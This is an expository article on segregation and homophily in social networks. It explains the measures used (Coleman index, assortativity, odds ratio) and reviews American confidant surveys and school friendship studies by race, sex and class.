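# Segregation in social networks by race, sex and other attributes, and its consequences for prediction

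## What it means for a social network to be segregated

In sociology, a social network is a set of people and the ties among them. A tie is any recorded relation between two people, such as friendship, confiding, an exchange of email or a joint arrest. Researchers usually draw the people as points and the ties as lines, and label each point with what they know about the person, such as age, race, sex, religion or schooling. In almost every such network, ties join similar people more often than dissimilar ones, a pattern called homophily. In *Birds of a Feather*, a review of research going back to the 1920s, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) found homophily in marriage, friendship, advice, work and even appearing together in public. They concluded that in the United States, race and ethnicity divide people's networks most sharply, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and sex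 in roughly that order.

A network is segregated by an attribute when ties between the groups it defines are relatively scarce. Segregation is a property of the whole network, and many different kinds of individual behavior can produce it. In *netseg*, the manual for a software package that measures segregation, Bojanowski (2025) reserves "homophily" for a person's own tendency to form relations with similar people, and notes that segregation can arise without it. Much of the literature uses "homophily" more loosely, for the observed pattern whatever its cause. Here, "same-group preference" refers to the personal tendency.

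### Craftown and Hilltown

Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton introduced the word "homophily" in a 1954 essay on friendship in two American housing projects. One, code-named Craftown, was a development of some seven hundred white families in New Jersey. The other, code-named Hilltown, was a low-rent project of about eight hundred families in western Pennsylvania, split almost evenly between black and white. Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan (2021), in *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks*, went through Merton's papers and identified them as Winfield, New Jersey, and Addison Terrace in Pittsburgh. In the 1940s Merton's team interviewed one member of almost every household, asking each person more than a hundred questions, including the names of their three closest friends.

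The essay divided homophily into status homophily, which is likeness in social position (including race, sex, age, religion, education and occupation), and value homophily, which is likeness in attitudes and beliefs. Lazarsfeld and Merton reported that friendships were almost entirely within race and within sex. To study values, they sorted the white residents of Hilltown, a housing project, by whether they thought black and white people should live together in housing projects and whether they thought the two groups got along in Hilltown. "Liberals" said yes to both, "illiberals" said no to both, and "ambivalents" opposed mixed housing but thought the two groups got along. Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues (2019) report in *Homophily* that liberals were 34% of the white residents but 45% of the friends of liberals, while illiberals were 21% of the white residents and 24% of the friends of illiberals.

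The gap for illiberals is only three friendships. Albrecht and colleagues found 12 in the archive, and chance predicts 9. The study team conceded in its unpublished report that such numbers were too small for reliable estimates. Lazarsfeld and Merton also left black residents out of the analysis of values because about 88% of them were liberal, which they thought left too few others to compare. The study is therefore weak evidence for value homophily, and it owes its reputation more to its vocabulary than to its data.

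A footnote to the essay gives a warning that later users of the term have often omitted: "homophily and heterophily are descriptive, not interpretative, concepts" (heterophily is the opposite pattern, ties between people who differ). Hilltown shows why the warning matters. The project housed black and white tenants in separate buildings, except for one building that it divided by floor. Women accounted for three quarters of the friendships analysed, and they had made most of those friends in or near their own building. The allocation of flats could therefore have produced much of the racial homophily, even if tenants had no preference for friends of their own race. The almost complete homophily by sex has an even plainer source, since the team did not count spouses as friends. According to Kurgan and colleagues, an unpublished 1949 manuscript by Merton, Patricia Salter West and Marie Jahoda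 goes further than the footnote and treats homophily as the result of social and cultural forces, present under some conditions and absent under others.

### Baseline and inbreeding homophily

Some homophily results from group sizes alone. Suppose a network of 1,000 people has 200 in a minority and 800 in a majority. If everyone chose friends at random, majority members would have about 80% of their ties within their own group, and minority members about 20%. McPherson and colleagues call this baseline homophily, meaning the same-group ties that the make-up of the available pool would produce by itself. They call any homophily above that level inbreeding homophily.

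Now suppose that minority members have 60% of their ties inside the group, and majority members 90%. (These figures are consistent, because 200 minority members with four cross-group ties each and 800 majority members with one each both give 800 cross-group ties.) The minority's share exceeds the 20% expected by chance by 40 percentage points. The majority's share is higher, but it exceeds its own chance level of 80% by only 10 points.

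The excess, which McPherson and colleagues call inbreeding homophily, includes more than the effect of personal preference. Their definition, given in a footnote, also covers the effects of any social structure smaller than the whole population, such as workplaces and clubs, and of any other attribute correlated with the one under study. If a minority is poorer than the majority and people befriend others of similar income, friendships will appear to be sorted by race even if nobody considers race when choosing friends.

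The example network can arise even if nobody prefers friends from their own group. Suppose the entire minority lives in a district that holds a third of the population, where it makes up 60% of residents, and the other two thirds of the population live in a district that is wholly majority. Everyone picks friends at random within their own district. Minority members then have 60% of their ties inside the group. Majority members have 40% if they live in the mixed district and 100% if they live in the other, for an average of 90%. This network has a great deal of inbreeding homophily when measured against the whole population, but none when measured within each district. The division between baseline and inbreeding homophily therefore depends on the pool of potential friends the analyst chooses, and a figure for either means little unless the pool is known.

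Baseline homophily has causes, just as inbreeding homophily does. In a firm that hires no minority workers, every tie between colleagues is a same-group tie, and all of this homophily is baseline relative to the firm's own staff. The ties do not show what determined the composition of the staff.

### Four measures on one network

The simplest measure is the share of all ties that join members of the same group. The example network has 5,000 ties: 600 within the minority, 3,600 within the majority and 800 between them. The same-group share is 4,200 out of 5,000, or 0.84. If people chose their ties at random, the share would be 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68.

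The share of ties that join members of the same group is hard to interpret on its own, because the share expected by chance depends heavily on the sizes of the groups. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) illustrate this in *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* with two networks of 100 nodes, in which a coin toss decides whether each pair is tied. Neither network has any tendency for like to join like, but the expected same-group share is 0.5 if the first has two groups of 50, and 0.96 if the second has groups of 98 and 2. The same happens in real data. One of the benchmark networks in their comparison, a two-group network called *questions* with 48,921 nodes, has a same-group share of 0.84, but its homophily is close to zero once they allow for chance.

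The sociologist James Coleman proposed a correction in 1958. It subtracts a group's population share from its share of same-group ties, then divides by the largest value this difference could take, which is one minus the population share. This gives (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5 for the minority and (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5 for the majority. A Coleman index of 0 means that a group mixes in proportion to population, and 1 means that it has no outside ties, so both groups here are halfway between the two.

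Physicists and computer scientists mostly use the assortativity coefficient, which Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks* (2003), defined for the network as a whole. It has the same form: the observed same-group share minus the share expected by chance, divided by one minus the share expected by chance. In symbols,

r = (Σ eᵢᵢ − Σ aᵢ²) / (1 − Σ aᵢ²),

where eᵢᵢ is the fraction of ties that lie within group i and aᵢ is the fraction of all tie ends that belong to members of group i. The chance level thus comes from tie ends and not from heads, so a sociable group counts for more than its numbers. In the example everyone has equally many ties, the distinction makes no difference, and r = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. For comparison, Newman calculated r = 0.62 for race among heterosexual partners in San Francisco, from a study of 1992. About 74% of those partnerships were within one of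 four racial groups, where random pairing would have given about 31%.

The two Coleman indices and the assortativity coefficient are all 0.5 here. They must be equal when a network has two groups, mutual ties and the same average number of ties in each group, because they all reflect the same shortage of ties between the groups. The Coleman indices can differ when one group has more ties per person, or when ties run in only one direction, as when a pupil names a friend who does not name her back.

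The odds ratio takes a different route. It is a calculation over pairs of people, including all the pairs with no tie between them. Bojanowski describes it as the odds that a same-group pair has a tie, divided by the odds that a mixed pair has one. The example network contains these pairs:

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | With a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two minority members | 19,900 | 600 | 3.0% |
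| Two majority members | 319,600 | 3,600 | 1.1% |
| One of each | 160,000 | 800 | 0.5% |

Ties connect 4,200 same-group pairs and 800 mixed pairs, while 335,300 same-group pairs and 159,200 mixed pairs have no tie. The odds of a tie are therefore about 2.5 times as high for same-group pairs as for mixed pairs, and an odds ratio of 1 would mean no segregation. In *Homophily in Complex Networks*, Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025) say this ratio has the advantage of not depending on the groups' relative sizes, but the drawback of being very sensitive to people with no ties. For example, adding 800 majority members with no ties lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 1.3, even though the existing ties stay the same.

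Although the two groups have equal Coleman indices, the table shows an odds ratio of 6.2 for the minority and 2.3 for the majority. A minority member has six same-group ties among only 199 people, while a majority member has nine among 799, so two minority members are far more likely to know each other than two majority members are. For the same 5,000 ties, then, the groups are equally segregated per person, relative to chance, but the minority is much more segregated per pair. Much of the technical argument about measures is over which of these two one wants to know.

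### What is wrong with assortativity

In *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, Karimi and Oliveira (2022) tested Newman's coefficient on artificial networks in which they had set the strength of homophily. In one case, a same-group pair was four times as likely to have a tie as a mixed pair. With two groups of equal size, r was 0.6. As they made the minority smaller, r fell towards zero, although the four-to-one ratio did not change. For a minority of 5%, their formula gives about 0.16.

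The value is low because members of a very small group have few fellow members to meet. Even if two people in the same group are four times as likely to be tied as two people from different groups, someone in that 5% minority has only about 17% of their ties inside the group. The low value is therefore a poor estimate of how strongly ties favor pairs from the same group, but it is defensible as a description of people's social circles, since most of a minority member's ties are to people outside the group.

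The coefficient can seriously mislead in comparisons between networks or across time, because it also depends on group sizes. On GitHub, a site where programmers collaborate, women were 6% of the users in Karimi and Oliveira's data. There r was 0.04, which most readers would take to mean no homophily, but the value adjusted for group size was about 0.15. Among computer scientists who publish together, the adjusted value hardly changed between 1980 (0.16) and 2010 (0.14), while r rose from 0.06 to 0.10 and women's share grew from 11% to 21%. That rise in r could easily be mistaken for growing separation of the sexes.

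Karimi and Oliveira make the adjustment by dividing the fraction of ties between each pair of groups by the product of those groups' population shares, then computing r from the results. Mironov and Prokhorenkova object that a completely segregated network then no longer has a fixed score, and neither does a random one. This is true of the formula as printed. However, Karimi and Oliveira's published values follow from their tie counts if one first rescales the divided fractions to sum to one. With that step, a completely segregated network scores 1 and a random one scores 0, so the objection seems to apply more to the notation than to the measure.

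Their complaints about Newman's original coefficient, r, are different. The first is that it has no fixed minimum. When three people from three different groups are all tied to one another, r is −0.5, and with four people from four groups it is −0.33, though neither network has a same-group tie. Newman knew this and thought it proper. With many groups, random mixing already pairs mostly unlike people, so a network with no same-group ties is closer to chance than a completely segregated one. This convention is reasonable but inconvenient. The second fault is harder to defend. Deleting a tie between two groups can lower r, because the deletion also changes how many tie ends each group has, which changes the chance level.

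Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose a replacement, unbiased homophily, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 under random mixing. For two groups it is (√(xy) − z) / (√(xy) + z), where x and y are the fractions of ties inside each group and z is half the fraction between them. In the example network it is (√(0.12 × 0.72) − 0.08) / (√(0.12 × 0.72) + 0.08), or about 0.57. In Karimi and Oliveira's artificial networks with the fourfold tilt, it is 0.6 whatever the size of the minority, and their own adjustment was meant to achieve the same independence from group size. It avoids the faults just described, except in a rare case where only one group has any internal ties. However, Mironov and Prokhorenkova also proved that no measure can have all the properties they require when ties are one-way, as they often are in friendship surveys.

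Whatever the formula, a single measure of segregation is an average and can hide important differences. Karimi and Oliveira show that r can be zero when the minority strongly favours its own members and the majority strongly avoids its own. Zero is accurate in the sense that everyone favours the minority to the same degree, so a person's own group doesn't affect whom they choose. But describing the network only as having "no assortative mixing" would leave out this strong preference for the minority. An average can also hide differences between parts of a network. In *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks*, Peel, Delvenne and Lambiotte (2017) constructed five networks of 40 nodes and 160 ties, all with an assortativity of exactly zero, in which the mixing around particular nodes followed quite different patterns. *Mixing patterns and individual differences in networks* (2018) reports substantial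 variation between individuals within groups in both of the networks it examines, so two groups with the same average may consist of people who mix very differently.

### From pattern to prediction

If ties tend to join similar people, then a person's ties are evidence about that person. Someone who has never stated their religion, age or politics may have friends who have, and an analyst or a program can use the friends' attributes to guess the missing one. Machine-learning researchers began measuring homophily largely for this reason. Their graph neural networks combine a person's own data with data from the people around them, and how well these models perform can depend on how similar connected people are. The guess can be made without knowing whether the segregation comes from preference, housing policy or a shared workplace, because all three produce the same kind of pattern in the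 ties. It also doesn't require the person's consent, because the information comes from other people. Such guesses can be less accurate for members of small groups, who may strongly favour their own group and still have many or even most of their friends outside it. A rule that assigns each person the most common attribute among their friends will then tend to mistake minority members for members of the majority.

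## Whom Americans confide in: national surveys

National figures on homophily come from surveys that ask a sample of Americans about the people in their lives. The General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running series of face-to-face interviews with American adults, first did this in 1985. Interviewers asked 1,531 people to name everyone with whom they had discussed "important matters" in the previous six months. For the first five names, they then asked about sex, race, age, education and religion, and about how close the named people were to one another. *The Discussion Networks of the American Population* (Marsden, 1985) describes the results, which were the first of their kind to represent the whole country. The average respondent named three people, and just over half of the average respondent's confidants were relatives.

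The question is vaguer than it looks. Some respondents had a haircut in mind when they answered it, according to research reviewed in *Social Isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006). But it does fairly reliably identify a small circle of close people whom respondents see often and turn to for advice. It misses weaker ties, which number from 150 to more than a thousand per person, depending on the estimate.

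### Scoring a circle of confidants

Marsden gave each circle of two or more confidants a diversity score for each attribute. For age and years of schooling, the score is the standard deviation of the confidants' values. For race and sex, he used the index of qualitative variation,

(1 − Σ pᵢ²) / (1 − 1/k),

where pᵢ is the share of confidants in group i and k is the number of groups. It is 0 when all the confidants belong to one group and 1 when they divide evenly among the groups. Two men and two women score 1, while three women and one man score 0.75. Marsden then compared the average score with the score for all the survey's respondents taken together.

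These scores measure how much confidants differ from one another, not from the respondent, so a white person whose four confidants are all black scores 0 for race. Marsden thought such circles unlikely, given what researchers already knew about homophily. In their 2001 review, McPherson and colleagues reported the survey's best-known figure, that only 8% of adults with two or more confidants named someone of another race. In Marsden's report, the 8% are the 96 people, out of 1,167, whose confidants were not all of the same race. Everyone in that group must have a confidant of another race, but the group leaves out people such as a black respondent who confides only in two white colleagues, so 8% is a minimum for the share who named someone of another race.

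The average score for race was 0.05, or 13% of the 0.38 for the respondents as a whole. The 2001 review describes this as less than a seventh of the diversity that random choice would produce. That slightly overstates the gap, because two or three people cannot reflect the variety of a whole population even if chosen at random. A random draw of n people has an expected score of (1 − 1/n) times the population's. For circles of the sizes Marsden found, this averages about 69% of the population score, or 0.26. Confidants thus still had only roughly a fifth of the racial diversity that random choice would give.

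### Race, age, education and religion

Part of this is baseline homophily, which comes from group size. White people made up 83% of the respondents and had the least diverse confidants, with an average diversity score of 0.03. The score was 0.12 for black respondents (10% of the sample), 0.18 for Hispanic respondents (5%) and 0.23 for everyone else (1.5%). But group size cannot explain all of it. McPherson and colleagues found that black Americans have more inbreeding homophily than white Americans, even though their circles are more mixed. Marriage within the race is not the whole explanation either, since the racial diversity of confidants was only a quarter of its potential among people who named no relatives.

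Age and education divide confidants much less. The average standard deviation of confidants' ages was 10.5 years, about 60% of the figure for all respondents. For education it was 1.8 years of schooling, or 56%. (Small numbers lower these percentages too.) On these figures education looks slightly more divisive than age, the reverse of their order in the 2001 review. The order differs because people confide in parents and children, who are a generation older or younger. When McPherson and colleagues excluded relatives, the age diversity of confidants fell to less than half of what random choice would give. In Claude Fischer's 1977 study of men in Detroit, 38% of close friends were within two years of the respondent's age, and 72% were within eight.

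Inbreeding homophily by education is strongest among people with very little or very much schooling, and there is a marked divide between those who went to college and those who did not.

Religion is harder to place on the same scale, because Marsden's report has no diversity score for it. Other studies show large differences between religious groups. Protestants in the United States have many Protestant friends mainly because there are so many Protestants, and they have the least inbreeding homophily of any religious group. Catholics have more, and Jews have the most. About 80% of married Jews had a Jewish spouse, though Jews were under 2% of the population, which gives a Coleman index of about 0.8. Religion also matters more in closer ties. People who lend each other money or help in an emergency tend to share a religion more often than people who chat about work or hobbies.

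### Why sex is different

The average score for sex was 0.68, against 0.99 for all respondents, so confidants were about 70% as mixed by sex as the population. Chance would produce almost exactly this difference, so it does not by itself indicate homophily. If every confidant were equally likely to be a man or a woman, circles of the sizes Marsden found would have an average score of 0.69, and 21% of them would consist of one sex only, compared with the 22% he found.

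The sex score is close to chance because two tendencies happen to cancel. Husbands, wives, parents, children and siblings bring both sexes into almost everyone's circle, while friends and colleagues tend to be of one sex. In Marsden's regressions, the sex score is 0.31 higher in a circle made up entirely of relatives than in one with none, which implies scores of roughly 0.8 and 0.5, on either side of the coin-toss figure. The race score is 0.08 lower in a circle made up entirely of relatives. Removing relatives would therefore probably make it easier to guess a person's sex from the sexes of their confidants, but harder to guess their race from their confidants' races.

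Men and women are about equally numerous and share households, so they have much the same neighbourhoods and family incomes. Much of the sorting by sex in childhood therefore has to come from children's own choices, which the section on schools discusses. Racial groups, by contrast, differ in size and often in income, schooling and residence, and each of these differences adds to homophily by race.

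Adults then enter workplaces and voluntary associations that are often heavily male or heavily female, so the ties they form there have considerable baseline homophily. In a firm where most staff are men, the women's networks are far more mixed than the men's. McPherson and colleagues also cite studies in which both men and women went to men for information and help in getting things done, but to their own sex for friendship and support. In Lois Verbrugge's 1977 study of adult friendship, 90% of men and 68% of women named someone of their own sex as their closest friend. In a study by Robert Huckfeldt and John Sprague, 84% of men reported discussing politics only with other men, although some of this reflects differences in reporting, since wives were much more likely to mention political talk with their husbands than husbands were to mention it with their wives.

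### From 1985 to 2004

When the GSS repeated the question in 2004, 15.4% of people with two or more confidants named people of different races, up from 8.9% in 1985. The 1985 figure differs a little from Marsden's because McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears weighted the answers to represent the population and used fewer racial categories. The country had also become more diverse, which would have made circles more mixed even if people chose confidants exactly as before. Dividing the confidants' average score by the population's roughly separates the effect of this growing diversity from changes in how people choose.

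| Attribute | Confidants, 1985 | Population, 1985 | Ratio | Confidants, 2004 | Population, 2004 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (index) | 0.05 | 0.34 | 15% | 0.09 | 0.53 | 17% |
| Education (years) | 1.77 | 3.59 | 49% | 1.48 | 3.17 | 47% |
| Age (years) | 10.35 | 20.89 | 50% | 10.34 | 18.37 | 56% |
| Sex (index) | 0.67 | 0.99 | 68% | 0.68 | 1.00 | 68% |

Population change accounts for most of the rise in confidants' racial diversity. Had the ratio stayed at its 1985 level, the confidants' score would have risen from 0.05 to about 0.08 without any change in how people chose. The rest of the rise may reflect slightly weaker racial segregation. People named fewer confidants in 2004, which lowers the score expected by chance. After adjusting for this, the racial diversity of confidants rose from about 21% to about 26% of the chance level. The scores are rounded to two decimals,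 so this increase is only weak evidence that segregation declined.

The trends for age and education are less certain than they look in the table. Marsden calculated population figures from the same 1985 survey without weights and got 17.91 years for age and 3.17 for education, both well below the weighted figures. With his figures, the ratio for age would have *fallen* slightly, from about 59% (his 1985 ratio) to 56%, and the ratio for education would have fallen by about nine points.

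Jeffrey Smith, with McPherson and Smith-Lovin, compared the two surveys on sex, race, religion, age and education. In a summary of that work, *Social networks are more demographically diverse than in the past*, Smith (2014) concludes that people's tendency to associate with others like themselves remained strong even as networks grew more mixed. He expects such change to be slow, because several intertwined factors must all move in the same direction before an attribute loses much of its importance.

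### The dispute over the 2004 survey

These comparisons drew less attention than an apparent decline in the number of confidants. Between 1985 and 2004, the average number people named fell from 2.94 to 2.08, and the share who named nobody rose from 10% to almost 25%. The press reported this as evidence that Americans had become lonelier. In 2009 Fischer argued in *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* that the decline was almost certainly an artifact.

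By then the survey's staff had found 41 people whom they had wrongly recorded as naming nobody, but correcting the error only changed the two percentages to 8% and 23%. Fischer's other evidence against the 2004 result is stronger. In the 2002 GSS, only 5% of people said they had no friends or relatives, apart from colleagues and family at home, with whom they felt close enough to discuss personal problems. In the 2004 survey, 80% of those recorded as having no confidants said they kept in touch with at least three friends or relatives outside work and home. Among people who belonged to four or more types of organization, the share naming nobody rose from under 3% in 1987, when the GSS asked a similar question, to 15% in 2004. It is hard to think of a social change that would leave so many people this active in organizations with no one to talk to. Fischer suspected either a technical error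 or tired respondents, since the question came late in the interview, after a long series of questions about organizations.

In *Models and Marginals* (2009), McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears accepted that the 2004 data contained too many zeros, as they had warned in 2006, but disagreed about what remained after allowing for them. Their model treats the answers as a mixture of two processes. In one, people gain and lose confidants over time, which leaves a predictable number of people with none. In the other, fatigue, poor cooperation or clerical error produces extra zeros. They estimated 42 false zeros in 1985 and 208 in 2004. Without these, the share of people with no confidants rose from 6% to 10%, and the average number of confidants still fell by about one.

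They also noted that a clear gap remains after excluding everyone who named nobody, though on their 2006 figures that gap is only about half a confidant (3.3 against 2.8). Excluding these people also does not fully correct for fatigue if the same fatigue led others to stop after one or two names.

Later work gave more reasons to doubt the 2004 survey. Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin, whose abstract Lewis (2013) reprinted in *Buddy system*, found that the number of names people gave depended significantly on who interviewed them, in both 2004 and 2010. Lee and Bearman, in *Important Matters in Political Context* (2017), focused on timing instead. The 2004 interviews took place during a highly polarized election, and the difference in network size between partisan and nonpartisan voters was larger that year than in any other GSS survey. There may have been a real decline, but the 2004 survey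 is poor evidence that it was large.

The finding that racial mixing rose is less vulnerable to this criticism than the finding that the number of confidants fell. Diversity scores exclude anyone with fewer than two confidants, so a false zero removes a person from the calculation. In the 2009 model, the odds of a false zero were about three and a half times as high for black respondents as for white ones, and black respondents had more racially diverse confidants in 1985. People also tend to name relatives first, so lists that stop early contain too many relatives, who are mostly of the same race. Both errors would make circles look less racially mixed than they were. The finding that mixing by sex held steady is less reliable, because extra relatives would make circles look more mixed by sex.

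### Recent surveys and the wording of the question

Surveys since 2020 have produced two very different sets of results. *Some of My Best Friends* (Cox, 2021) reports on a 2020 survey of Americans' core social networks, the people closest to them. Only 7% of non-black Americans had a black person in their core network, 8% of non-Hispanic Americans had a Hispanic person, and 4% of non-Asian Americans had someone Asian or Pacific Islander. If people picked just three close contacts at random, about a third of non-black Americans would have at least one who was black. Only 3% of non-Jewish Americans had a Jewish person in their core network and 1% of non-Muslims had a Muslim, although 60% of non-Jews knew someone Jewish and 44% of non-Muslims knew a Muslim.

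Brookings' *Interracial cooperation in the United States* gives the other picture, from a more recent survey with Gallup of 4,883 adults, weighted to the 2023 population. More than half reported a close friend of another race, and 72% reported at least one friend of another race, close or not. The two surveys measure different things. The Brookings figures include minorities, most of whom have many white people around them, and count friends of any other race together, whereas Cox treats each group separately. They also treat Latino or Hispanic as a racial category and count a multiracial friend once in each of that friend's groups. Only 5% of the people Gallup approached took part.

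The wording of the question also affects how many cross-race friends people report. GSS respondents first name their confidants and only then give each person's race. When people are asked directly about friends of another race, they search their memories for one and often find somebody they would not have named as a confidant. McPherson and colleagues warn that direct questions bring cross-race ties to mind more readily than same-race ones, and that respondents may also give the answer they think the interviewer wants. Gallup's respondents answered online, without an interviewer, but they had to say how many friends they had in each racial group, which invites the same kind of search.

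Even if people recalled all their friends perfectly, the share with at least one friend from another group would be a weak measure of segregation. In the example network from the first section, everyone can have a friend from the other group, although the Coleman index is 0.5 for both groups.

Brookings also found that 83% of adults called race "not at all important" in choosing friends. Some may have said so because it was the respectable answer, but people who are sincerely indifferent to race can still have segregated networks, as in the first section's example of the two districts. In the same survey, black workers reported that 60% of their clients were not black, whereas 88% of all adults are not black. The average black respondent lived in a county that was 74% non-black, which suggests that residence accounts for about half of the gap.

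## Friendship in schools: race, class and sex

The General Social Survey shows whom people confide in, but not whom they could have chosen instead. A school survey can show both. If nearly every pupil fills in a questionnaire, researchers have a list of potential friends, with each pupil's own report of their race, sex and family, and can compare the pupils someone named with those they did not. They can then separate opportunity (who attends the school) from what happens among the pupils once they are there.

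The best-known data of this kind come from the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent to Adult Health, or Add Health. In the 1994–95 school year, about 90,000 American pupils in grades 7 to 12 (roughly ages 12 to 18) took a survey that let them name up to five male and five female friends. The data also show when only one of two pupils named the other as a friend. Add Health is a poor guide to segregation by sex, because the separate lists prompted pupils to name both boys and girls, but it is much more useful for race and class.

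Figures are hard to interpret without this information about the pool. In *Friendship Diversity and Adolescents' Civic Action and Commitment to Social Change* (2026), white adolescents reported that 57% of their friends were white, while black adolescents reported that 9% of theirs were. The meaning of this gap depends on whether the two groups attended the same schools.

### Race and the make-up of the school

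Moody (2001), in *Race, School Integration, and Friendship Segregation in America*, used Add Health to examine whether pupils in integrated schools also have integrated friendships. Friendship segregation, measured by the odds ratio, is generally higher in more racially mixed schools, but it peaks in moderately mixed schools and is lower in the most mixed ones.

Pupils can be more segregated in this sense and still have more friends of other races. Suppose a same-race pair is 1.5 times as likely to be friends as a mixed pair in a school that is 95% white, and three times as likely in a school that is 60% white. About 3% of a white pupil's friends would belong to other races in the first school, and about 18% in the second. Moody's result is therefore compatible with a study cited in *Promoting Cross-Racial and Ethnic Friendships in Schools* (2025), in which pupils at more diverse American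 high schools formed and kept more cross-race friendships.

Moody also found less segregation in schools where pupils of different races took part in the same extracurricular activities, and in schools where pupils mostly made friends within their own grade. The first finding fits contact theory, which holds that people become less prejudiced when they cooperate with members of another group on equal terms. But friends often join a team or club together, so mixed friendships can also produce mixed activities. Separation by grade may reduce segregation by shrinking the pool from which each pupil chooses friends, since smaller pools tend to produce more mixing, as the next part explains.

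Cross-race friendships are also rarer in middle school than in elementary school. McPherson and colleagues, in their 2001 review, describe a 1988 study by Wesley Shrum and colleagues in which third-graders, who are eight or nine years old, had about two thirds of the cross-race friendships that chance would produce. Middle-schoolers had about a tenth. Children may care more about race as they grow older, but middle schools are also usually larger than elementary schools and more likely to teach pupils in separate groups by attainment, so preference may not explain the whole drop.

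### Why larger schools are more segregated

Cheng and Xie (2013), in *Structural Effect of Size on Interracial Friendship*, showed that population size alone can increase segregation. They simulated pupils who preferred friends of their own race but also cared about other things. Science News reported that the simulated population was 80% one race and 20% another, as in the example network, and ranged from 50 to 1,000 pupils. Cross-race friendships became rarer as the population grew, although its racial make-up and the pupils' preferences stayed the same.

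To see why, suppose a minority pupil wants a friend of the same race who has a combination of interests found in one pupil in 20. A school of 50 has only nine other minority pupils, and there is a 63% chance that none of them has those interests. The pupil may then have to choose between a friend of the same race and one of the roughly two majority pupils, out of 40, who have the interests. A school of 1,000 has 199 other minority pupils, and about ten of them will have the interests, so the pupil can easily find such a friend.

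In the simulation, school size had a stronger effect on segregation when pupils cared about more characteristics in a friend, and a weaker effect when chance played a larger part in who became friends. Cheng and Xie then examined the friendships of 4,745 pupils in Add Health and also found more segregation in larger schools. John Yun, an education researcher, objected in Science News that pupils at a small rural school may not want the same things in a friend as pupils at a big urban one. The simulation cannot rule this out, and the real schools differed in more than size.

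If Cheng and Xie are right, two schools with the same racial mix and the same preferences can have different odds ratios because one is larger, so an odds ratio does not directly measure how much pupils prefer their own race. A shortage of suitable companions may also explain why high-achieving black pupils tend to have fewer friends. *Friendship Formation by Race and Abilities*, which also uses Add Health, argues that these pupils meet few similar peers at school, and that some earlier researchers overlooked this when they thought peers were rejecting them for "acting white".

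### Class: differences between schools and within them

Socioeconomic status (SES) is a person's position as indicated by measures such as income, education and occupation. Using Add Health data, Rosche (2026), in *Social Closure in U.S. High Schools?*, found that about 60% of socioeconomic segregation in friendships reflects differences in the make-up of schools and about 40% arises from friendships within schools. Friendships were less segregated by SES than by race, but the exclusion of low-SES pupils from high-SES circles was about as strong as exclusion by race.

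Rosche found that racial segregation is mutual but socioeconomic segregation is one-sided, because many low-SES pupils name high-SES pupils who do not name them back. In a hypothetical school with equal numbers of low-SES and high-SES pupils, each pupil names four friends. Low-SES pupils name two from each group, while high-SES pupils name three from their own group and one from the other. The Coleman index is then 0 for low-SES pupils and 0.5 for high-SES pupils, and in at least half of the cases where a low-SES pupil names a high-SES pupil, the high-SES pupil does not name them back.

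The direction of friendship ties matters for a model that predicts a pupil's SES. In this imaginary school, the friends a low-SES pupil names are a cross-section of the school, but two thirds of the pupils who name a low-SES pupil are low-SES themselves.

Rosche attributes the 40% that arises within schools more to racial homophily, differences in popularity between SES groups, and triadic closure (the tendency of two people with a common friend to become friends) than to differences in the courses and activities that pupils take. Pupils who choose friends by race will also sort by class if one racial group is poorer than another, so the 40% does not only reflect a preference for one's own class.

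Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Social capital II*, made a similar division using data on 70.3 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44. They assigned friendships to six settings in which people meet, which were high schools, colleges, workplaces, neighbourhoods, religious groups and recreational groups. "High-SES" here means above the national median. For each group, such as a particular school, they measured exposure, based on the share of members who are high-SES, and friending bias,

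1 − (high-SES share of a person's friends in the group) / (high-SES share of the group's members).

If 40% of a school's pupils are high-SES but only 30% of its low-SES pupils' friends are high-SES, the friending bias is 1 − 0.3/0.4 = 0.25. For low-SES pupils, friending bias equals the Coleman index with the school as the population, which here is (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25.

About 42% of the average low-SES person's friends were high-SES, compared with about 77% for the average high-SES person. Chetty and colleagues calculated how far this gap would close if low-SES people made friends in the same mix of settings as high-SES people, then if they also had the same exposure in each setting, and finally if they also had the same friending bias. The table shows these results alongside Rosche's and a second comparison by Chetty and colleagues, between ZIP codes (US postal code areas).

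| What the study divides | Mix of settings | Who is present | Friendship among those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosche: segregation by SES among high-school friends | not included | about 60% | about 40% |
| Chetty and colleagues: gap between low- and high-SES people | 12% | 42% | 46% |
| Chetty and colleagues: gap between low-SES people in ZIP codes where they have the fewest and the most high-SES friends | 11% | 73% | 16% |

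Both of the lower rows come from the same Facebook data, but friending bias accounts for 46% of one gap and 16% of the other because bias differs sharply between low-SES and high-SES people and much less between areas. Each percentage therefore applies only to its own gap, and no single split between exposure and bias is correct for American friendships as a whole. The figures also depend somewhat on the order of the steps, because exposure and bias multiply each other.

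There are other reasons to expect Rosche's figures to differ from those of Chetty and colleagues. Rosche studied adolescents, whose SES is that of their families, while the main Facebook analysis uses people's own SES as adults. If two friends come from poor families and only one prospers, they count as the same class in Add Health but as different classes in the Facebook data. Facebook friendships also require both people to agree, so the Facebook data cannot capture the unreturned choices that Rosche found.

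The two studies also treat popularity differently. High-SES people have more friends on average, which raises the high-SES share of everyone's friends. Chetty and colleagues calculate that if SES did not affect whom people befriended, low-SES people would have a friending bias of −11% instead of zero. Their measure therefore understates homophily, whereas Rosche counts popularity among the causes of segregation within schools.

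The most important difference is the choice of pool. If a school puts most of its richer pupils in advanced classes, a researcher who treats the school as the pool will find high friending bias, while one who treats each class as the pool may find little bias but large differences in exposure. Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the pool, as it did for the two districts in the first section, and say that the distinction between exposure and bias depends on the policy being considered. A school is a sensible unit for judging a change in attendance boundaries, but a poor one for judging how the school sorts pupils into classes.

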